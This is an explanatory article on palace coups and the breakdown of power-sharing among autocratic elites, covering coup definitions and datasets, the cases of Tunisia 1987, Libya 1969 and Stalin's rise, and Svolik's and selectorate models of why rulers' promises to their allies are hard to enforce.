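# Palace coups and the breakdown of power-sharing among ruling elites

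## What a palace coup is

A palace coup is the removal of a ruler by members of the group that governs with him, after which that group remains in charge. The country gets a new president or king but keeps much the same ministers, generals and ruling party. Political scientists who build datasets usually call this a reshuffling coup, in contrast to a regime-change coup, in which the plotters throw out the ruling group and its rules along with the ruler. Most of the statistical research covers autocracies since the Second World War, and much of it is about why rulers and their closest allies fall out when they have a lot to gain from sticking together.

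Similar questions come up at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because their leaders also depend on a small group of people who may be able to remove them. OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The extent of the similarity has to be tested case by case, because a company answers to courts and shareholders and its people are free to leave.

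### The ruler and the ruling coalition

An autocracy is, roughly, a state whose government does not owe its power to fair and competitive elections. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, whose dataset *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* covers 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010, count a country as autocratic if its executive came to power by some route other than reasonably fair, competitive elections in which at least a tenth of the population could vote. They make allowances for indirect election and for lawful succession to an elected leader. They also include countries where an elected government later restricts competition, for instance by arresting opposition politicians, or where the army keeps a popular party off the ballot. The ruler is whoever holds the top post in an autocracy.

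Most dictators do not directly control enough resources to govern alone, so they agree to share power with a set of notables, under a deal that no outside authority can enforce (Boix and Svolik 2009). Svolik calls these notables the ruling coalition. In Soro's restatement of his definition in *Concepts Slovik*, the coalition consists of the individuals who support the dictator and, jointly with him, hold enough power to guarantee the regime's survival. Svolik (2012) distinguishes two conflicts that every dictator faces, one with the masses he rules and one with the elites he rules alongside. Palace coups arise from the conflict with the elites.

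Defining the coalition is easier than saying exactly who belongs to it. Geddes and her co-authors mean the small group that actually makes the most important decisions, which they think excludes most members of a ruling party. The ruler needs this group's support to stay in office but often has considerable influence over who is in it, and formal rules rarely settle its membership. In *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships*, Kim and Sudduth give members of a military junta's governing council or a communist politburo as typical insiders. They distinguish insiders from "coalition outsiders", who hold posts in the government or the security forces but are kept by the ruler from positions that carry influence and privileges. A colonel in a neglected branch of the army would be an outsider in this sense.

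Some researchers define the circle around the ruler much more broadly. V-Dem, a project that measures political regimes, uses the term "regime support groups" for any groups whose withdrawal of support would substantially raise the chance that the regime loses power. These can include large parts of society. The narrower definition is more useful for palace coups, because the people involved must be close enough to the ruler to remove him and well enough placed to carry on without him.

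### What counts as a coup

The most common starting point is Powell and Thyne's definition in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, which describes a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state apparatus to unseat the sitting executive.

A coup has to target the chief executive. Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over bad food rations were staging a mutiny, because nobody challenged the prime minister. In Argentina in 1959, the military forced out President Frondizi's cabinet, but Frondizi stayed, so Powell and Thyne do not count that as a coup either.

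The perpetrators of a coup must come from inside the state, though they may have foreign backing. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 was a coup because Iranians carried it out, with help from the CIA. Idi Amin's defeat in 1979 was not a coup, because the Tanzanian army removed him. Powell and Thyne have good reason to count civilians inside the government as perpetrators, since coups often begin among civilian politicians and the army decides only later whether to go along. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, failed in 1962 because too little of the military supported him. A definition limited to soldiers would leave out cases like his and make coups look more successful than they are.

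"Illegal" separates coups from ordinary pressure. In 2008, amid massive protests, General Anupong bluntly advised the Thai prime minister to step down, which he was entitled to do. "Overt" excludes plots and rumours, which governments sometimes invent to justify a crackdown. A coup attempt doesn't have to involve deaths, and most are bloodless. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the men who deposed Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed. Powell and Thyne concede that the one-week line is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to guessing what the plotters wanted.

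These exclusions greatly reduce the number of events that count as coups. Powell and Thyne took 1,259 alleged coups from 14 earlier lists and could confirm only 450. They found no evidence that anything had happened in 171 of the other cases. Nobody had openly moved against the executive in another 167, and 153 were insurgent fighting.

### Palace coups and regime-change coups

That definition does not depend on who governs afterwards, so separating the two kinds of coup also requires a definition of a regime. Most of this literature uses the one from Geddes and her co-authors, who define a regime as a set of rules, written or unwritten, that settle which group supplies the country's leaders and who has a say in choosing them and in making policy. A regime in this sense can outlast a ruler. When Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, another officer from his inner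 circle, Hosni Mubarak, took over and the regime continued.

When one officer ousts another, Geddes and colleagues check whether the successor comes from the same inner circle. If he does, only the leader has changed. If the circle changes too, the regime has ended, even though officers run the country before and after. This happens, for example, when officers from one ethnic group displace officers from another in a country where ethnicity is central to politics.

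Kim and Sudduth argue that coalition insiders typically launch palace coups to keep their own positions while removing a ruler who has cheated them or governed badly. Regime-change coups, the more common type among attempts against autocrats, typically come from outsiders who oppose the whole ruling group. A coup's type is defined by what survives it, so the plotters' identity is a strong clue to the type but doesn't settle it.

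#### Tunisia, 1987

Habib Bourguiba had led Tunisia since independence in 1956 and had been president for life since the mid-1970s. On 2 October 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Longtime Tunisian Leader Deposed by Prime Minister* (1987), he promoted his interior minister, the army general Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, to prime minister. Five weeks later, Ben Ali deposed Bourguiba and became president.

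Meisler (1987), in *Tunisia Calm as Bourguiba Is Replaced*, described how Ben Ali removed President Bourguiba. Ben Ali had quietly appointed a commission of doctors to examine him. Troops surrounded the palace after midnight. At six in the morning on 7 November, seven doctors reported that Bourguiba's health no longer allowed him to do his job, but gave no details of the illness. Half an hour later Ben Ali announced the removal, and within hours he took the oath before parliament. The constitution provided for the prime minister to succeed a president who died, resigned or became incapacitated, but it had no procedure for establishing incapacity, so Ben Ali improvised one by choosing the doctors. In his declaration to the nation, Ben Ali (1987) cited their report and took over the presidency and the command of the armed forces under article 57.

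Why Ben Ali moved when he did is less certain. The CIA's *Tunisia* (1987), a memorandum written nine days afterwards, linked the timing to Bourguiba's insistence on retrying Islamists already sentenced to long prison terms so that they could be executed. Observers quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Relief greets unexpectedly smooth changing of the guard in Tunisia* pointed instead to Bourguiba's constant cabinet reshuffles. Ben Ali apparently feared that he would be replaced as prime minister if he travelled to a summit in Amman. Both explanations are guesses from the days just after the coup, and both could be true.

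The case for calling this a palace coup is that little changed apart from the president. Ben Ali kept many of Bourguiba's ministers, including the key economic ones. The Destourian Socialist Party, which had ruled since independence, stayed in power. The CIA took the small number of changes in the cabinet and the military as a sign that the officer corps supported Ben Ali. Two of Bourguiba's closest associates did lose their posts, and the new government detained several people, including Bourguiba's son, though it soon released most of them. Ben Ali, who went on to govern for 23 years, promised to abolish the life presidency and allow more parties.

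#### Libya, 1969

On 1 September 1969 a group of officers led by Muammar Qaddafi overthrew King Idris while he was abroad. *Qaddafi the Man and His Rise to Power* (2013), published by ADST, an American association that collects diplomats' recollections, describes the coup as bloodless. It surprised most observers, who had thought a military takeover unlikely in the king's lifetime. According to *Implications of the Libyan Coup*, a CIA memorandum that the U.S. State Department later published, the army had only 8,000 men and the royalist police greatly outnumbered it. The analysts did not know who the plotters were but believed there were perhaps 50 to 60, mostly captains and lieutenants.

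These men had no place in the king's ruling coalition and no reason to keep it. Their Revolutionary Command Council abolished the monarchy and declared a republic. Within days, the CIA reported at the time, the council announced that it would run the country itself rather than form a new cabinet. After September, Libya's ruler came from a council of junior officers instead of a royal family, so Kim and Sudduth list Libya among their standard examples of regime change, along with Egypt in 1952 and Iraq in 1958.

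A coup in a monarchy does not always count as a regime-change coup. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators*, whose appendix classifies each coup, treats an attempt by officers to oust a monarchy as regime change only if the officers were not allied with a faction of the royal family. Its table of reshuffling coups includes Oman in 1970, where the sultan changed but the dynasty stayed, and Tunisia in 1987.

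### Uprisings, civil wars and self-coups

Both countries had another upheaval in 2011, and neither was a coup in the ordinary sense. Ben Ali left office on 14 January after what Global Voices' *Tunisia* (2011) describes as a popular uprising. The crowds that pressured him held no positions in the state. History's *Qaddafi leads coup in Libya* recounts how mass protests in February set off a civil war between revolutionaries and loyalists. Powell and Thyne use mass participation to distinguish such events from coups. A few dozen people with the right posts can carry out a coup, whereas uprisings and civil wars involve large numbers of people who need not have any tie to the government.

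Insiders often influence how an uprising ends even if they did not start it, which can blur the line between an uprising and a palace coup. Geddes and her co-authors point out that after Ben Ali fled, military and civilian elites who had supported him cooperated to move Tunisia towards democracy.

In a self-coup, unlike a palace coup, the perpetrator is the ruler. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, defines it as a rapid, illegal power grab by a sitting national leader to weaken the institutions that check him, and finds 147 between 1950 and 2022. Powell and Thyne leave such events out of their data because nobody is trying to unseat the executive. But if the institution that a ruler weakens is a party committee or a military council, the people losing power are his own allies, who are also the people best placed to carry out a palace coup.

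### Why the coding is hard

Meisler called Ben Ali's takeover a "bloodless, constitutional coup". That phrase is close to a contradiction under Powell and Thyne's definition, which requires a coup to be illegal, yet they list the takeover as a successful coup. If one accepts the doctors' judgement, a prime minister lawfully succeeded an incapacitated president. But Ben Ali picked the doctors and there were troops around the palace, so the legal form looks like a cover. This second reading seems better supported, but it requires a judgement about whether the legal procedure was genuine. Powell and Thyne excluded 45 other alleged coups because the attempt to remove the executive was legal. Their data will therefore omit a ruler whose allies remove him by a proper vote, even if the event otherwise resembles a palace coup.

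The commander of a presidential guard is both a soldier and, because of his post, a member of the president's inner circle. If he deposes the president but leaves the regime in place, "military coup" and "palace coup" are both accurate, because the first refers to his profession and the second to the regime's survival. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* counts an event as a palace coup only if at least one plotter is a serving member of the military or security forces with a publicly known rank outside the cabinet. Its data therefore exclude conspiracies confined to civilian ministers.

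Failed attempts are the hardest to classify because the coder has to decide what would have happened if they had succeeded, as two cases from Haiti show. In 1970 Colonel Octave Cayard took three coast guard ships and shelled the area around François Duvalier's palace. The coders classify this as attempted regime change because Duvalier had completely sidelined Cayard's branch, his strongest security forces were outside the regular chain of command, and a government under Cayard would presumably have excluded the Duvalier family. In 1989 four colonels and lieutenant colonels kidnapped the ruler, Prosper Avril, and offered the presidency to a major general who had been foreign minister. He refused, and the presidential guard rescued Avril. The coders classify this as a failed reshuffling. The plotters held similar ranks in both cases, so the classification depends on how close they were to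 power and whom they would have put in charge.

By default, the coders count an attempt to restore the officers' power against the ruler as a reshuffling coup. But if they think the plotters would have governed without the ruler's ethnic group, or without his family in a regime that has already passed from father to son, they count it as attempted regime change. Because some attempts to stop a ruler from gathering all power in his own hands are therefore counted as attempted regime change, the number of reshuffling coups probably understates how often allies resist such a ruler.

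Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) observed in *The Varieties of Coups D'état* that no global dataset recorded two theoretically important facts, who the coup-makers were and what they wanted, so they built one called Colpus. Researchers are still revising their lists of coups. The Cline Center, which keeps its own record of coups since 1945, added 67 events in version 2.2.1 of its data, 47 of them after checking Colpus. An earlier release corrected the entry for 6 January 2021, which the Cline Center now classifies as both a coup by dissidents and a self-coup.

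## How many rulers are removed by insiders

Researchers often say, as Kim and Sudduth do in their first paragraph, that the greatest danger to a dictator comes from inside his own regime. The evidence is usually Svolik's dataset of authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2008. The claim holds up well if "inside the regime" means anywhere in the government or the armed forces, but it is much weaker if it means the small group that governs alongside the ruler.

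### Svolik's figures

About two thirds of the dictators in Svolik's data lost power by non-constitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those, according to the summary of Svolik's book in *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern 2016). Researchers usually report that insiders removed 205 of 303 leaders, or 68%, and that popular uprisings removed about 11%.

These percentages leave out everyone who left office constitutionally. About two thirds of all the rulers left by non-constitutional means, and insiders removed about two thirds of those, or about 45% of the total. That is more than the remaining third or so, but it isn't a majority. Kim and Sudduth nevertheless cite Svolik for the statement that an "overwhelming majority" of authoritarian leaders lose power through coups rather than through regular transitions, uprisings or civil wars. Their next sentence cites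 Frantz and Stein, who attribute about one third of leader exits to coups. The gap between a third and 45% probably comes from different lists of leaders and different rules about what counts as a coup.

A share of exits also gives heavy weight to unstable countries, because each ruler counts once however long he lasted. A country that goes through six juntas in a decade adds six times as many exits as one where a single ruler governs for 40 years and dies of natural causes. McGovern calculates that the median dictator in Svolik's data served three and a half years and the mean was 7.2 years. Only about a tenth lasted 20 years or more. The 45% is therefore a poor guide to the risk facing a ruler who has already been in office for a long time.

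### Who counts as an insider

Svolik counts anyone with a post in the government, the army or the security services as an insider, from a captain in a provincial garrison to the defence minister. Kim and Sudduth call this wide group "regime members" and point out that every potential coup plotter belongs to it, since a coup is by definition attempted by people inside the state. Saying that coups come from regime insiders is therefore close to a tautology, but Svolik's data do show that coups removed about six times as many rulers as popular uprisings did.

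Treating soldiers as outsiders and civilians as insiders doesn't help either, because some officers are at the centre of power and others are nowhere near it. In autocracies with a party supporting the regime, Kim and Sudduth found military officers on the party's executive committee in 61% of the yearly observations. Researchers therefore have to find out who the plotters were.

Kim and Sudduth use Colpus, a dataset built by Chin and colleagues, to count 310 coup attempts in autocracies between 1946 and 2010. Of these, 117 (just under 38%) were palace coups and 193 were regime-change coups. The palace coups include Argentina in 1970, where one senior officer replaced another. The regime-change coups include Yemen in 1962, where a junta ousted a monarchy, and Gambia in 1994, where a junta ousted a single-party regime.

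On this coding, fewer than half of coup attempts in autocracies come from the inner circle. The coding may somewhat understate the inner circle's share, because coders sometimes classify an attempt to stop a ruler's power grab as attempted regime change. But palace coups would be a majority only if the coders had misclassified at least 39 of the 193 regime-change attempts, or about one in five. That many errors seems unlikely but possible, because failed attempts are hard to classify.

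The two kinds of coup also seem to have different causes. Earlier research had established that poverty predicts coups in general, but Chin and colleagues find that it predicts only regime-change coups. If that is right, a ruler becomes safer from excluded officers as his country grows richer, but not noticeably safer from his own allies.

### Attempts and successes

Well-placed plotters launch fewer coups but succeed much more often. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) sorts 477 military coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2017 by the position of the officer in charge. "Elite officers" are members of ruling juntas, defence ministers, chiefs of staff and heads of branches such as the navy or the republican guard. All other plotters are "combat officers", even if they are generals.

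This scheme classifies coup leaders by political position rather than rank. Colonel Nasser was a political outsider when he led Egypt's 1952 coup, so Albrecht and colleagues class it as a combat officer coup even though a general, Naguib, took part. When Nasser led another coup in 1954 to push Naguib aside, he sat on the ruling junta and so counts as an elite officer.

Combat officers led 286 of the attempts and succeeded in 29% of them. Elite officers led the other 191 and succeeded in 76.4%. That is about 83 successful coups by combat officers and 146 by elite officers, so elite officers led 40% of the attempts but 64% of the successful ones. This is the best evidence that rulers who fall to coups tend to fall to people near the top. Selection may explain part of the gap in success rates, since a chief of staff is well placed to judge his chances and can drop a weak plot before anyone hears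 of it.

Combat officers led about 66% of coup attempts in sub-Saharan Africa and 45% in Asia. They have led 36 of the 54 attempts since 2000.

The 64% is not a share of palace coups, because Albrecht and colleagues include coups against elected leaders, such as those in Thailand in 2006 and Egypt in 2013, and exclude coups led by civilians. An elite officer may also bring down the regime he belonged to. In the article's statistical model, a coup attempt by elite officers makes a change from one autocratic regime to another more than ten times as likely in that year and the next two, while an attempt by combat officers makes it about seven times as likely. The model includes failed attempts, so elite officers' higher success rate probably accounts for some of the difference. Even so, the result does not fit well with the article's description of these coups as adjustments within the ruling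 coalition.

By a rough calculation, about 60% of successful coups against autocrats were palace coups. This assumes that the palace coups in Kim and Sudduth's count succeeded as often as elite officers' coups, and the regime-change coups as often as combat officers' coups, which gives about 89 successful palace coups and 56 successful regime-change coups. The real share is probably lower, because some of the elite officers who succeeded changed the regime.

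| Data | What the share is of | Who counts as an insider | Insiders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Svolik, 1946–2008, from McGovern | Autocrats' non-constitutional exits | Anyone in the government or armed forces | About 68% |
| The same | All autocrats | The same | About 45% |
| Kim and Sudduth, 1946–2010 | Coup attempts in autocracies | Plotters who would keep the regime | Just under 38% |
| Albrecht and colleagues, 1950–2017 | Military coup attempts in all countries | Officers in the political elite | 40% |
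| The same | Successful military coups in all countries | The same | About 64% |

About half of coup attempts succeed, across all types of plotter. The latest release of the Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, covering 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 realised coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. The success rate is 54% without the conspiracies and 41% with them. The Cline Center also records what type of actor started each coup and what happened to the deposed leader. The totals cover democracies as well as autocracies and include self-coups, so 472 is not the number of autocrats removed by coups.

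### The trend since the Cold War

These totals pool periods in which autocrats lost power in quite different ways. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2014), in *Autocrats now more vulnerable to being ousted by revolt*, extended Svolik's data to 2012 and found that coups had removed about half of the autocrats who lost power in the 1960s and 1970s, but less than 10% in the most recent decade. Revolts, which they define as exits caused by mass protests, uprisings, strikes or riots, rose from 4% of exits during the Cold War to 12% after it, and accounted for one in four between 2010 and 2012. That last figure covers only the three years around the Arab uprisings, so it is weak evidence about the long run.

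One reason for the decline in coups is that there are fewer military regimes. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* reports that these regimes made up 38% of autocracies between 1940 and 1990 and now make up less than 10%. In a military regime, a coup is close to the normal way of changing the leader, like a vote of no confidence in a parliament. Coups toppled two of the three leaders of Argentina's dictatorship of 1966 to 1973. The juntas in which officers used to depose one another have mostly gone, so a good part of the decline was probably in palace coups.

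Kendall-Taylor and Frantz also credit Western governments that began to suspend aid after coups against elected governments. These suspensions did not always last. The United States partly resumed military aid to Egypt within a year of the 2013 coup. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz think social media made large protests easier to organise, but concede that rulers can also use it to track their opponents.

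The decline in coups doesn't show that insiders remove fewer rulers. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz write that revolts now unseat a larger share of autocrats than coups do. They also write that revolts are less frequent than "insider-led ousters", which include decisions that elites make behind closed doors. If both statements hold for recent years, insiders must be removing a fair number of rulers without a coup.

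Later data suggest that the rise of revolt did not simply continue. *Only a Moment in Time* (Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues, 2026) examines protest campaigns with at least 1,000 participants between 1900 and 2019, allowing their estimated effect to vary over time. For most of the twentieth century, autocrats who faced mass mobilisation were more likely to lose office. After 2010 the effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Mobilisation also used to make coup attempts more likely, but that effect faded earlier, in the 1990s.

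This does not directly contradict the earlier figures, because Kendall-Taylor and Frantz measured the share of fallen autocrats who were ousted by revolts, whereas Dahl and colleagues estimate how much a campaign raises the chance that the ruler will fall. Mass protest has remained frequent, so revolts could still account for a sizeable share of exits even if each campaign raises that chance by less. But the 2014 suggestion that revolts might oust more and more autocrats now looks doubtful. Dahl and colleagues explain the weaker effect of campaigns by arguing that ruling coalitions have become more cohesive, because rulers are better at monitoring possible challengers and rewarding loyalty. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, the behaviour of a ruler's allies matters even when the pressure on the ruler comes from mass protest.

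Coups have since become more common again in Africa. In the Colpus data, updated through 2022, 13% of African countries had suffered a coup in the previous two years, six times the share four years earlier. This suggests that the figure of less than 10% was a low point, but the data include coups against elected governments, so they don't give a new share for autocrats. Dahl and colleagues' data end too early to cover these coups.

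### What the datasets miss

The largest gap in coup datasets is plots that fail early. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* listed 443 realised coups, 352 attempts and 205 conspiracies in a release covering the years to 2023. By early 2026, realised coups had risen by 7%, attempts by 16% and conspiracies by 37%. Of the 161 events added between the two releases, 113 came from checking cases that Powell and Thyne had discarded and cases in Colpus, rather than from recent events. Researchers have probably found nearly all the successful coups since 1945, but their lists of plots are still growing quickly.

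For many plots, the only source is the government that says it stopped them. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Coup Data Codebook 2015* (2015) separates thwarted and alleged plots from attempts, and relies on officials' reports for both kinds of plot. The data may understate how often insiders plot, because a ruler who catches a close ally plotting may prefer to send him abroad as an ambassador and say nothing. Rulers may also invent plots to purge loyal but powerful allies, which would inflate the count.

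A forced resignation will look voluntary unless the threat behind it becomes public. If the generals privately tell a ruler to go and he announces his resignation the next morning, coders may have no overt attempt to record. Missing these cases lowers the insiders' recorded share of exits, and it matters more if insiders now prefer quiet methods to coups.

Coders also have to assign a single cause to exits that had several. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz list Hosni Mubarak among the rulers whom protest brought down in 2011. Dahl and colleagues describe the same case as one in which the elites abandoned their ruler but did not then support competitive democracy. Classing his fall as a revolt is reasonable, but it leaves out his allies' role.

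### How strong a claim the figures allow

By a rough estimate, palace coups in the strict sense account for 13% to 27% of autocrats' exits from power. Coups of all kinds account for between a third and 45% of exits. Palace coups make up 38% of successful coups if they succeed as often as other coups, and about 60% if they succeed as often as coups by elite officers. Multiplying the two low figures gives the bottom of the range, and multiplying the two high figures gives the top. The figures come from datasets with different countries, years and definitions, and they leave out rulers whose allies forced them to resign quietly.

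At most, the figures show that between 1946 and 2008 people inside the state removed far more autocrats than popular uprisings did, and plotters who already held high office were the most likely to succeed. Most coup attempts against autocrats came from outside the inner circle, but most of the successful ones may well have come from inside it. These insiders did not always want to keep the regime they had served.

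## Why a ruler's promise to share power is hard to enforce

The plotters of a coup risk execution if it fails, and the ruler loses his office and perhaps his life if it succeeds. Both sides would usually do better under a power-sharing bargain, in which the ruler gives his allies a decent share of posts, revenues and decisions, and they leave him in office. The most common explanation of why these bargains still break down is that the ruler cannot make his promise believable.

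### No court above the ruler

A president who promises his defence minister control over army promotions can later take it back. The minister cannot rely on the courts, as an unpaid supplier could, because the president can ignore the judges or replace them. This is a commitment problem, in which people do not believe a promise because nobody can force its maker to keep it later.

Commitment problems also arise outside dictatorships. Egorov and Sonin (2024), in *Authoritarian Institutions*, trace the idea through research on slavery, monetary policy and the causes of war. They argue that the problem is worse for autocrats because they face fewer constraints. With few exceptions, US presidents have had no trouble committing to leave after two terms, but an autocrat who makes the same promise can often find a way around the term limit later.

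Giving allies money does little to make a ruler's promise enforceable, since he can stop paying next month. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023) therefore say in *Authoritarian Power Sharing* that a ruler shares power only if he also shifts some of it to the other side, so that he would lose something by breaking the deal. Appointing a separate defence minister can do this. The minister gets a salary and perks, but he also deals directly with the officers who command troops, so he can threaten a coup if the ruler tries to remove him.

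A minister who commands troops can use them to enforce a ruler's promise to share power, but he can also use them against a ruler who has kept every promise. Meng and colleagues call this the threat-enhancing effect. It gives even a well-meaning ruler a reason to take back the power he has shared.

Written rules do little to secure a power-sharing deal where institutions are weak. A ruler can agree to let a party committee or a high court decide certain questions, so that his allies don't need soldiers to protect their share of power, but he can easily pack the committee or close the court. His allies know this, so they discount the promise from the start. In Sudan in 2019, the military promised elections within 39 months, but no institution was strong enough to enforce the promise, and the military was still in power in 2022.

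In most autocracies this leaves the allies with one means of enforcement, a credible threat to remove the ruler.

### What loyalty costs

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows how that threat sets the terms of the bargain. Suppose that a successful coup is worth 10 to the allies and a failed one costs them 10. If *p* is the chance of success, a coup is worth on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10.

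To keep his allies loyal, the ruler must give them at least as much as they would gain on average from a coup. If a coup would succeed with probability 0.85, he must give them 7. At 0.6 he must give them only 2, and at 0.5 he can give them nothing, because their average gain from a coup would be zero.

A small shift in power can therefore change the bargain substantially. If a coup's chance of success falls from 0.85 to 0.6, a drop of less than a third, what the ruler must give allies to keep them loyal falls by more than two thirds.

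Now suppose the ruler promises his allies 7 while a coup has a 0.85 chance of success, and then replaces enough garrison commanders to lower that chance to 0.6. He can then cut the payment to 2 without giving his allies a reason to rebel. He may have been sincere when he promised 7, but that doesn't protect them. If they expect him to replace the commanders, their best move is to stage a coup first, while it is still worth 7.

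That suggests allies should react to any attempt by the ruler to gain strength. But many rulers gain strength and stay in power, so something must be stopping their allies from reacting.

### Svolik's model

In *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, Svolik (2009) models a dictator who shares power with a ruling coalition but can use his position to acquire more of it at the coalition's expense. The coalition tries to deter him by threatening a coup. This sequence repeats for as long as he stays in office.

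The ruler moves first, either keeping to the bargain or taking more than his agreed share, for example by putting a loyal client in charge of an intelligence service. His allies cannot directly observe whether he is cheating, which is the monitoring problem. They see only imperfect signs, such as an unexpected appointment that may have an innocent explanation.

The ruler's allies must decide whether signs of a power grab justify a coup. If they ignore every sign, the ruler can safely break the promise to share power. But if they act on every sign, they will sometimes risk their lives to punish a ruler who has done nothing wrong. They therefore tolerate some suspicious behaviour, and some real power grabs go unpunished.

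Each power grab that goes unpunished strengthens the ruler and makes a later coup less likely to succeed. The allies then have less reason to attempt one the next time they see a warning sign, so the ruler has less to fear from trying again. After enough successful grabs, the ruler knows that the allies would no longer carry out their threat of a coup.

Svolik calls the regime a contested autocracy before that point, while the allies can still remove the ruler, and an established autocracy afterward, when they no longer can. An established autocrat still has ministers and generals, but he can dismiss them whenever he wants.

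Most rulers in the model do not get that far. In the illustration above, suppose that each power grab lowers the chance of a successful coup by 0.05 and has a one in ten chance of provoking a coup. The ruler needs seven grabs to lower the chance of success from 0.85 to 0.5, where his allies' threat is no longer credible. The first grab carries an 8.5% risk of removal and the seventh a 5.5% risk. Over all seven, he has about a 40% chance of being removed, even though his allies let nine grabs out of ten pass.

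A ruler's first attempts to take power from his allies are the most dangerous because the allies are still strong, so he has reason to time them carefully. Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, uses a formal model to predict that dictators are more likely to eliminate rivals when the rivals' ability to stage a coup is temporarily low. Allies can take precautions too. Egorov and Sonin describe a model in which oligarchs would all benefit from a leader able to stop them fighting over property, but choose a weak one because they fear that a strong one would take the property himself.

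McGovern objects that Svolik writes as if a ruler could transfer an ally's power to himself. When a ruler dismisses a popular general, the general's following may disperse, or it may survive and help a challenger later. McGovern argues that a power grab mostly destroys power. The ruler can still gain, because what matters is his strength relative to anyone who might organise against him. This seems right, and Svolik's model needs only a small change to accommodate it, because the chance of a successful coup falls whether the ruler acquires the general's troops or scatters them.

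### How contested and established rulers leave office

If the model is right, rulers in contested autocracies should face a constant risk of a coup and often lose power to one. Established rulers should stay in power much longer and leave for reasons their allies do not control, such as old age, a popular uprising or a foreign invasion.

Nobody can observe directly when a ruler has become established, so Svolik used time in office as a stand-in, on the reasoning that a ruler who has lasted has probably accumulated power. In his data, the yearly risk of losing office falls the longer a ruler has served. The way rulers lose office changes as well:

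| Years in office when the ruler lost power | Share who fell to a coup |
|---|---|
| 1–5 | 78% |
| 6–10 | 74% |
| 11–15 | 52% |
| 25–30 | 12% |

The model predicts this pattern, but other explanations could also produce it. For example, rulers get old, and natural deaths become more common after decades in office. This lowers the share of exits caused by coups even if the risk of a coup never changes. Among the autocrats in McGovern's data who took office in 1990 or later, four of the seven who left after 14 years or more did so because of ill health or old age, compared with 4% of those who left earlier.

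Ageing can't be the whole explanation, though. If the risk of a coup stayed constant, other kinds of exit would have to become 26 times as frequent for the coup share to fall from 78% to 12%. A ruler nearing 30 years in office would then face more than six times a new ruler's total risk of losing office. Svolik found that this total risk falls with time, so long-serving rulers must face fewer coups.

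Rulers may also differ from the beginning, an explanation that is harder to rule out. Incompetent or unlucky rulers fall early, and those who remain were always going to be difficult to remove. The average risk of being removed would then decline with time even if no ruler took power from his allies. McGovern makes a related complaint, that using length of tenure to explain length of tenure is close to circular. She proposes measuring cabinet turnover instead, since replacing ministers is at least an action a ruler takes toward his allies.

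The model is about coups by the ruling coalition, but Svolik's broad count of insiders also includes junior officers who were never part of the bargain. The figures are convincing evidence that coups become rarer the longer a ruler stays in power, but only weak evidence that these rulers became safe by taking power from their allies.

### Stalin and the Soviet leadership, 1922–1934

In *And Then There Was One!*, Svolik (2012) begins his chapter on personal dictatorship with Joseph Stalin, who started as a little-known associate of more famous revolutionaries. He quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk, who divides Soviet history into two periods by the structure of supreme authority, oligarchy and dictatorship, with dictatorship existing only under Stalin.

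Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in April 1922. The post looked administrative, but it gave him great influence over party appointments. Lenin, the party's leader, was already ill. In notes dictated the following winter, he urged his colleagues to remove Stalin from the post. The leadership considered the notes in May 1924, four months after Lenin's death, and kept Stalin. Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, who were governing alongside him, were more worried about Leon Trotsky, the head of the Red Army, than about Stalin.

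In the model's terms, this was a contested autocracy, or something looser, in which Stalin's colleagues could probably have removed him by a vote. Trotsky lost his command in January 1925. By December, Zinoviev and Kamenev had turned against Stalin and challenged him at a party congress, where delegates loyal to him heavily outnumbered them. They then allied with Trotsky, and by the end of 1927 the party had expelled all three.

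Nikolai Bukharin had helped Stalin defeat Zinoviev and Kamenev. When he opposed Stalin's harsh methods of taking grain from the peasants in 1928, few people of comparable standing remained to support him, and he lost his seat in the Politburo, the party's top committee, in November 1929. Stalin was still governing with a group of senior colleagues in the early 1930s, so it is hard to name the year he became established. After the murder of the Leningrad party chief, Sergei Kirov, in December 1934, Stalin had Zinoviev and Kamenev arrested. Both were shot in 1936, and Bukharin was shot in 1938.

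Svolik's mechanism fits the appointments well. Each one was routine and had a plausible purpose, and their combined effect became obvious only when Stalin's rivals tried to outvote him. Each time they lost, the group that could have removed him also lost some of its most prominent members. The expulsions fit less well because they were done openly. Zinoviev and Kamenev helped remove Trotsky from his position.

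### Selectorate theory

Another influential account, by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, starts from the number of supporters a ruler needs. In their terms, the selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support is enough to keep the leader in power. A leader with a small winning coalition can afford to buy each member's support with private rewards, while one who needs millions of supporters does better to spend the money on public goods such as roads and schools.

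The size of the coalition also affects loyalty. If a ruler needs 10 supporters out of a selectorate of 1,000, a supporter who defects to a challenger cannot be sure of a place in the new coalition, because the challenger will also need only 10 people and can choose from all 1,000. If the choice is close to random, the defector's chance is about 1%, so he will stay with the present ruler for a fairly modest reward.

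In this theory the ruler keeps his promises because, as McGovern explains, he knows his supporters will replace him if they see him keeping too much for himself. A challenger can't easily outbid him either, since the incumbent has a record of paying and the challenger can only make promises. In equilibrium the incumbent stays in office indefinitely. To explain why rulers do fall, the theory needs another factor, such as an economic crisis that shrinks the payments and makes an honest ruler look like a cheat.

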